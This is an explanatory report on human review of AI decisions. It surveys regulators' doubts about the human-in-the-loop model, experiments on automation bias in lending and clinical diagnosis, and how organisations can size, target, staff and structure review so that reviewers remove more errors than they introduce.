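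### Why UK and international officials look beyond the human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that oversight can rely so heavily on a person in the loop. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 industry participants told the Bank of England that the model was breaking down as firms used AI on a larger scale. Firms have an interest in this conclusion, since reviewers are expensive.

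In May, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important (reported in Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a reason the following month in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum. She said that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything they do. The Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* adds that Breeden thought more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability might be necessary.

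This argument leaves room for human review where people have time to do it. A bank that refuses 200 mortgages a week can have someone read each refusal, but nobody has time to approve every payment by an agent that makes thousands an hour. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) reports that the head of the FCA called for both clear accountability and "the right human oversight" in a 2026 speech.

The case for stressing overall accountability is that senior managers can make changes that a reviewer such as a trader can't, like redesigning the pop-up, filling the vacancy on the monitoring desk or installing a hard limit. If they must answer for the result, they have a reason to make those changes. The UK's rules for senior managers in finance apply this principle to named individuals.

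But accountability mostly takes effect after the damage is done, and the Citigroup case shows how slowly it can bring change. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been raising concerns about the firm's controls since April 2018. The next month, the firm lost $2.7 million after a monitoring desk missed an alert in a system that didn't rank alerts by size. Internal auditors reported further weaknesses, and the firm fixed most of the problems that they and its compliance staff identified. It was accountable to two regulators throughout. Yet the London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the $444 billion order.

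## Whether people catch AI errors: trials and field studies

Hard limits can't stop every error, so hospitals and banks rely on people to notice the rest. Researchers have tested how often people notice these errors, mostly in medicine.

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that she corrects, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a loan officer changes 60, correcting 30 errors and introducing 30 new ones. Her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is only about 3%, but the bank still makes 50 wrong decisions. Her override rate, the share of all outputs she changes, is 6%, and it would be 6% even if all 60 changes had been mistakes.

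### An experiment with lenders and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. The researchers, based mainly at the EU's Joint Research Centre, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as loan applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and received a loan worth about €4. They could repay as much of it as they liked.

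The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers gave 474 of them a fair AI model and 477 a generic one, while 460 worked without AI. Those with AI saw a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic contributed to it. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

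The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they tended to prefer women to men. With the fair AI this gender gap disappeared, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI throughout, but as a group they earned no more than those without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The overrides weren't selective enough to keep the AI's discrimination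 out of the professionals' decisions. A high override rate at a bank is therefore not evidence that its officers are catching unfair refusals.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with and without AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

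The stakes were a few euros, and borrowers could keep the money without consequences. A real loan officer has a credit file, usually decides on one application at a time, and knows that an examiner may read the decision. She might be more careful, but she might also not know that her software favours men, which the participants knew from the start. The experiment is better evidence that a warning and the power to override can fail to stop discrimination than of how much discrimination would get through at a real bank.

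### Medical experiments in 2023

In medicine, researchers more often plant the errors themselves. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

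| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected, which was below half even in the most experienced group. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged without one. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step.

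For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with an ordinary AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one.

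About half of the clinicians also saw an explanatory image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The biased model's images highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour expected this to reveal the bias, but clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The drop was 2.3 points smaller than without the images, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was an online survey of relatively young clinicians, who may have known less about such images than a radiologist would.

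A third study from that year found much more benefit than harm. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI cases, with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they still made with AI.

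That percentage looks high mainly because so few mistakes were left. In every 1,000 readings, the clinicians made about 128 mistakes without AI and 36 with it, and automation bias caused about 16 of the 36. A hospital would accept that tradeoff, but the 16 patients might object, especially if an unaided doctor would have read their scans correctly.

### Doctors and language models

More recent experiments use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can give a diagnosis and explain it fluently, so a wrong diagnosis may look as well argued as a right one.

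In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from such errors. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14 points.

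Those scores cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, the doctors lost about 28 points in those cases. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. Nor does it show that the course was useless, because untrained doctors might have lost more.

A doctor can also agree with an AI's wrong diagnosis by coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Those who could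 not see it did so 38.8% of the time, because a case that misleads the software can also mislead a doctor. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the AI's influence than 55.8%, though with so few doctors it was not statistically significant.

The assistant helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. The cases were deliberately hard, and the doctors without AI could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant look better. The study lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

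Experience seems to help people catch AI errors, though how much is unclear. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. More senior residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

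The junior residents' score fell from 92% to 48% on cancers that the AI had wrongly rated as lower risk. The cases were fictional, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists, and the residents didn't interpret actual images. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists read real images, and wrong suggestions misled them much more than they misled the senior residents in this study. Hospitals therefore can't assume that seniority will protect patients from AI errors.

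Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% by itself, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians who use AI. Some of the doctors may have asked it poor questions, and others may have overruled good answers. GPT-4 is now old, but a better model would not by itself solve either problem.

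### Screening programmes and working clinics

The most encouraging evidence comes from breast screening. Sánchez reviews the three main analyses of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest.

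Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. The trial also counted cancers found between screening rounds, to check whether the software caused radiologists to miss dangerous ones. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard-reading group, which showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

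These results are for the radiologists and software together, so they don't show how often a radiologist spotted a cancer in a scan that the software had scored as low risk. MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can safely replace some second readings with software, but weaker evidence that the remaining radiologist catches the software's errors.

AI also improved detection in trials of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In one trial of 685 patients, software marked suspicious spots on the live video. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without. Much of the gain in the first trial was in small growths, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

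Evidence from ordinary clinics is more mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe two studies from Kenya, where primary-care clinics used a language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful advice in 115. The advice reached the final notes in 67 of those visits and was left out in the other 48, or 42%. This is only a rough measure of how often clinicians caught harmful advice, since a clinician who never read the advice would also have left it out. In 118 visits, a risk that existed beforehand was fully resolved.

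A later trial in Kenya randomly assigned groups of patients, 9,691 in all, to care with or without the AI. It found no significant difference in treatment failure rates after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious harm to the AI. That is reassuring about safety, but hospitals presumably buy such tools to improve patients' outcomes.

Clinicians had trouble with automated advice long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases. They caught about 75% of the errors, a far better rate than in most of the planted-error experiments, but patients still received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

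### Skill loss after AI use

People who work with AI may become worse at the same task without it. In one colonoscopy study in Sánchez's review, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. If AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it would now miss adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found them.

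The study compared two periods without random assignment, so different patients or busier clinics could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors recovered their skill. Still, the result should worry a hospital that plans to rely on unaided doctors during an outage. It also matters for everyday oversight, because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided is unlikely to notice one that the software has missed.

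### Interventions that improved reviewers' decisions

Few researchers have tested a remedy against planted errors, but Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal and a numerical rating produced by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9.

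The trial tested the warnings as a package, so it doesn't show which part worked. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves, and other models may easily spot a mistake that ChatGPT would not normally make. In practice, language models are often trained on similar data and may make the same mistakes. The traffic light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor might trust that diagnosis even more.

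A general warning that an AI tool is unreliable is probably not enough to help clinicians catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable. Knowing that a tool makes mistakes doesn't help doctors much unless they can tell which cases to doubt.

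Explanations have had inconsistent effects. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the areas it had relied on. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the gain from highlighting was not significant. Among 86 intensive-care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, simple explanations influenced drug doses no more than a recommendation alone. The doctors' opinions of the explanations' usefulness didn't match the explanations' effect on prescriptions, so a hospital can't evaluate explanations just by asking staff whether they find them useful.

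Written reasoning may work better than highlighted images. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

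Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 25–31% with the brief answer and 63–80% with the list. These percentages rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format. The reasoning was much better than the list at keeping radiologists from following a wrong diagnosis, but no better than the brief answer. Its advantage over the brief answer seems to come at least partly from radiologists accepting more of the right diagnoses, which is valuable but different from catching errors.

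Another option is to withhold the advice most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues used their MRI data to identify a range of AI outputs that often misled clinicians, and estimated that hiding these would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated this from past readings and have not yet shown that it works with clinicians who know the software sometimes withholds its advice.

### Why the results differ

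Whether clinicians benefit from an AI tool depends largely on how often it is wrong. Jabbour's figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. If a tool behaves like the biased model in a share *p* of cases and like the ordinary model in the rest, the average change in accuracy is 2.9(1 − *p*) − 11.3*p* percentage points, which is zero when *p* is about 0.2. On average, clinicians would therefore gain from the tool if it went wrong in fewer than about one in five cases, even though they were poor at catching its errors.

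This explains how AI can improve care in a screening programme while planted errors do great damage in a laboratory. Good overall results are therefore weak evidence of effective oversight, because the benefit may come almost entirely from the software being right. An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. A tool that is wrong for 5% of patients easily passes the calculation even if those patients are all women with unusual symptoms.

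Errors also vary in how easy they are to check. When software marks a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at it and decide. To check a diagnosis for a patient with six vague symptoms, she may have to repeat most of the reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI output as it becomes harder to verify. Even in colonoscopy, though, this check works only for spots the software marks, not for growths it misses.

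Many people recommend that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Sánchez describes this as part of good practice, but as a proposal, not a finding. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the improvement may have come from the chatbot and not from ranking the diagnoses beforehand.

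However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a view, but barely helped if they saw them afterwards. Forming a view first may protect doctors against wrong advice but also make them less willing to accept correct advice. This approach looks least worthwhile for tools that are nearly always right.

Feedback should help people learn which outputs to distrust, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The Joint Research Centre experiment didn't test this. Feedback can also mislead people, as it may have misled the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Loan officers also get incomplete feedback, because they eventually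 learn which approved borrowers failed to repay but seldom learn whether someone they refused would have repaid.

The evidence on workload is indirect, because none of the experiments above deliberately varied it. In MASAI, detection improved while the reading workload fell sharply. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts were repeated, and responded less to colonoscopy prompts later in a sequence of procedures. AI can also add work, as it did in the Spanish simulation, where consultations took 10.7% longer. If a clinic doesn't allow for the extra time, its doctors will probably spend less time checking the AI's output.

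### From the laboratory to daily practice

In most of these experiments, a third to a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. In one typical study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), half of the 20 brain scans contained at least one false alarm from the software. A hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong this often. Participants may have become suspicious after the first few mistakes, in which case their hit rates overstate how often people catch errors in daily practice. Psychologists have also found that people searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and real AI errors are usually rare.

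Other differences make laboratory results too pessimistic. A doctor with a written case can't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and no one suffers if she is wrong. On a ward, she may also notice the error later, when the patient doesn't improve. The Kenyan studies illustrate that a bad recommendation doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. Harmful advice reached patients' notes in one study, but the other found no measurable rise in treatment failure.

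Laboratory studies also last only an hour or two, which is too short for the tool or its users to change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model in American veterans' hospitals whose false positives increased over time. Staff who learned to trust it early would have had an outdated idea of its accuracy. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that outside researchers found was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. It scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not exposed the weakness, perhaps because clinicians saw one patient's alert at a time.

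Field trials would answer more of these questions, but they are scarce. A 2026 review cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin found 4,609 published studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. Even a large trial may provide little evidence about how people handle rare errors. If screening software misses one cancer per 1,000 women, radiologists at a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year have only 20 chances a year to catch a miss. The hospital may not learn about the cancers they also miss until the women return with symptoms.

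## What an organisation must put in place for human review

Reviewers miss some of an AI system's errors and overturn some of its correct outputs. An organisation that adds human review needs to know whether its reviewers remove more errors than they introduce. That depends on how often the AI is wrong, which cases reviewers see and the conditions they work under, much of which the organisation controls.

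### When review reduces errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to analyse human review. Psychologists use this theory to study judgements based on unclear evidence. It separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error when unsure). According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, simple accuracy figures often fail to separate the two. For example, an officer who overturns many loan recommendations may be good at spotting errors or just quick to suspect them.

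Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewers' hit rate and *f* their false-alarm rate. Reviewers then correct a share *h·p* of all outputs and spoil a share *f*·(1 − *p*). If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, review lowers total errors only if

*h·p* > *f*·(1 − *p*).

Suppose a lender's AI makes 10,000 loan recommendations a month, of which 4% are wrong. Loan officers review them all, correcting 60% of the wrong ones (their hit rate) and overturning 5% of the right ones (their false-alarm rate). The lender's figures throughout this section are illustrative. The officers correct 240 of the 400 errors, but they also overturn 480 of the 9,600 right recommendations. Review therefore raises the total number of errors from 400 to 640.

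With a 60% hit rate, review helps only if the false-alarm rate is below 2.5% (0.6 × 0.04 ÷ 0.96). The limit is low because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. Raising the hit rate by one percentage point removes four errors a month, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds 96.

The result changes if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful overturn. Without review, the 400 errors do as much harm as 4,000 wrongful overturns. With review, the 160 remaining errors do as much harm as 1,600 wrongful overturns, and reviewers add 480 actual ones, for a total of 2,080. Review then roughly halves the harm, although it increases the number of mistakes. It would do more good than harm as long as the false-alarm rate stayed below 25%.

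The lender can also change how sure officers must be before they overturn a recommendation. The three policies below assume officers of about the same sensitivity. (The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and it is about 1.9 in each case.)

| When officers overturn | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total errors | Harm if a missed error counts ten times |
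|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no review) | 0% | 0% | 400 | 4,000 |
| Only when almost certain | 33% | 1% | 364 | 2,776 |
| When fairly sure | 60% | 5% | 640 | 2,080 |
| On slight doubt | 80% | 15% | 1,520 | 2,240 |

If the two mistakes are equally serious, only the strictest policy is better than no review. If a missed error is ten times worse, the strictest policy is the worst of the three. The lender therefore can't tell its officers when to overturn a decision until it has decided how serious each mistake is. The lender and its applicants may disagree, because the lender loses most from unpaid loans and applicants lose most from wrong refusals. It would be sensible to rate the mistakes separately for approvals and refusals and to record the reasons, so that an examiner can challenge them.

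A more accurate AI system can make human review less worthwhile. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches made by commercial face recognition software. Even without training, they removed a significant share of the false matches at a range of settings. But at the strictest setting, where the software made the fewest false matches, their detection rate was less than half what it was at looser settings, presumably because the remaining false matches were the most convincing.

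If the lender's AI improved so that only 2% of its recommendations were wrong, but the officers' hit rate fell to 30%, the officers would correct 60 errors a month and introduce 490 new ones. A hit rate measured on the old version of a tool therefore does not reliably predict the hit rate on the new version.

### Which cases to review

The lender could review every recommendation, only those in a high-risk tier, or a random sample. For the comparison below, suppose that the high-risk tier has 2,000 cases, including 300 of the 400 errors. Suppose also that officers spend six minutes on each case and perform as before.

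| Method | Hours a month | Errors corrected | Errors created | Total errors afterwards | AI errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 240 | 480 | 640 | 160 that officers overlook |
| High-risk tier | 200 | 180 | 85 | 305 | 120 that officers overlook, 100 in files nobody opens |
| Random 10% | 100 | 24 | 48 | 424 | 16 that officers overlook, 360 in files nobody opens |

Reviewing the high-risk tier is the only method here that reduces total errors, and it takes a fifth as long as full review. It works because 15% of the tier's recommendations are wrong, so officers have fewer correct ones to change by mistake for each error they can catch. But this depends on sorting the recommendations well, because if the tier had only an average error rate, officers would correct 48 errors and create 96.

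A lender might sort applications by whether the score is close to a threshold, whether income data is missing or contradictory, and whether the applicant resembles people in the AI's training data. It should also consider the consequences of a mistake separately from its likelihood. A large mortgage application may be easy to assess but still deserve review because an error would be so harmful.

This method misses the 100 errors in files nobody opens. An AI system can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and sorting that relies on its confidence will put that case in the low-risk tier. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice for a US food-benefit programme. Staff reviewed either only the cases that AI flagged, or those cases plus some of the others through ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect,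 reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 for the combined approach. However, under the combined approach, a flagged case got no further review if the first reviewer failed to correct it.

Random sampling corrects few errors, but it shows the lender what is happening in the cases it otherwise ignores. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) explains that to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q*, the lender must audit about 3/*q* cases and find no errors. For a rate below 1%, that is about 300 cases. The auditors must also be good at finding errors. If they notice only 60% of them, finding none in 300 cases shows only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

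The sample should include approvals as well as refusals. Refused applicants may complain, but someone who got a loan they can't afford is unlikely to report the mistake until much later.

Full review still makes sense when the law requires it, or when a missed error would be so harmful that many false alarms are worth accepting. It is also a reasonable way to start with a new tool, because the lender doesn't yet know which cases are risky. The lender can narrow the review once it has enough audited cases to justify doing so.

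### Time per case and workload

At six minutes a case, full review takes 1,000 hours a month. If each officer has about 120 hours a month for review after meetings, leave and training, the lender needs eight or nine officers.

Extra review time brings diminishing returns. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error that exists. If the lender's officers find 60% of errors when they spend six minutes on a review, they would find 84% with twelve. They would correct about one error every four hours in the first 1,000 hours, and about one every ten hours in the second 1,000.

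Under the same model, checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below *κ*/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the cost of a missed error in minutes of work and *R* is the cost of repairing one that a reviewer finds. For the lender's officers, *κ* is about 6.5 minutes. If a missed error costs ten hours of work and a repair takes ten minutes, the limit is about 1.1%. The low-risk tier, where 1.25% of recommendations are wrong, is only just above this limit, and the model overstates the value of checking because it leaves out false alarms. The exact formula also depends on how officers find errors. If they find most errors in the first minute or not at all, doubling the checking time will achieve much less.

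A lender should time experienced officers as they review its cases without a deadline, and then work out how many officers it needs. If managers instead divide the available hours by the number of cases, they can end up with a review time like Cigna's 1.2 seconds. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions.

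Targets can undermine these measures. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets that put volume before accuracy, and many staff processed the notices without a proper review. A lender that requires officers to review a minimum number of files each day should expect much the same, because the minimum encourages them to rush. It can set a daily maximum instead.

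The lender also has to plan for growth, since AI makes it cheap to process more applications. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half because applications triple. At the lender, 30,000 recommendations with a 2% error rate would contain 600 errors instead of 400, and full review would take 3,000 hours. The lender should decide in advance whether to let cases wait or review a smaller tier when officers can't keep up. Otherwise the officers will probably spend less time on each file.

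### Selecting and training reviewers

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to do it without the AI. A lender can test this by giving candidates old files with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong, and measuring their hit and false-alarm rates before they handle real cases. Reviewers should also be independent of anyone who benefits from a particular decision. The ICO's *Human review* guidance adds that reviewers should be able to influence senior managers, and that an organisation that outsources review should check that the contractor follows its instructions.

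Training should include real failures of the tool. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. The EDPS also suggests telling reviewers which kind of mistake to watch for. The consequences of a mistake can range from annoying a bank customer whose payment is wrongly blocked to the death of a patient whose cancer is missed.

Reviewers also need practice with errors because they rarely see any. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Hiring more reviewers won't fix a mistake that most of them make. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly increased the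 share they missed, because extra votes help only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

Epping and colleagues then tested a remedy with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers, and participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. Among the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the known-answer images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms. None of the participants was checking an AI system, so the size of the effect may not carry over to that task. The same change could easily leave the lender worse off. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the hit rate has to rise by at least 24 percentage points for every point added to the false-alarm rate to make up for the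 extra false alarms.

### What reviewers see, and in what order

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking whether information is available to the reviewer, whether she will notice it, and whether she will interpret it correctly. A loan officer needs the applicant's documents as well as the score, and the screen should show missing data prominently. Overturning a recommendation should also be as easy as accepting it.

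Good material can make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check the documents in court cases where the defendant has not responded. Reviewers whose tool gave them citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without the tool, and took 24% to 34% less time on most of the legal requirements they checked. Pointing reviewers to the relevant page probably leaves them more time to think about it.

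More detail isn't always better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models as overseers of other AI systems' work, with and without a detailed record of how the work was done. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the detailed record would reduce missed errors from 7 to none but raise false alarms from 195 to 300. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it concerned reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. People may react differently, so an organisation can run the same comparison with its own staff before giving them more detail to review.

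Reviewers should also know how often the tool is wrong in the type of case they are reviewing. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When given an error rate for the drafting system that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment tested only one AI model, but a supplier's optimistic accuracy claim could plausibly have a similar effect on human reviewers.

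The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should decide before they see the AI's output. A practical compromise is to require this only for high-risk cases that can wait a few minutes. A loan officer, for example, would read the file, record a provisional decision, see the AI's recommendation and then make her final decision. This takes longer, but the lender learns how often she changes her mind and whether she was right to. If she usually abandons correct decisions to agree with the AI, her review adds little protection.

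Interface design cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of time or authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

### Authority, records and escalation

An officer's job description should say that she may overturn the software's recommendation without asking permission. That authority is less useful if she expects trouble for using it, so her manager shouldn't judge her by how often she disagrees with the software.

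Where wrongful overturns are the main problem, the lender can ask a second officer to confirm each overturn. In the full-review example, the first officers want to overturn 720 recommendations, and 480 of those overturns would be mistakes. If the second officers are equally skilled and judge independently, they confirm 144 of the 240 good overturns and 24 of the bad ones. Total errors fall from the original 400 to 280, for an extra 72 hours of work. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both officers are likely to misjudge a confusing file. And if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful overturn, confirmation raises the total harm from 2,080 to 2,584. A hospital looking for urgent patients would generally want the opposite rule, letting either reviewer move a patient up the queue.

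Two reviewers can also each assume that the other is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they used their oversight template to write down who decides what, and at what threshold, in a hiring system with two official overseers. The EDPS recommends a documented procedure for resolving disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a high-confidence AI output, with senior management as the last resort.

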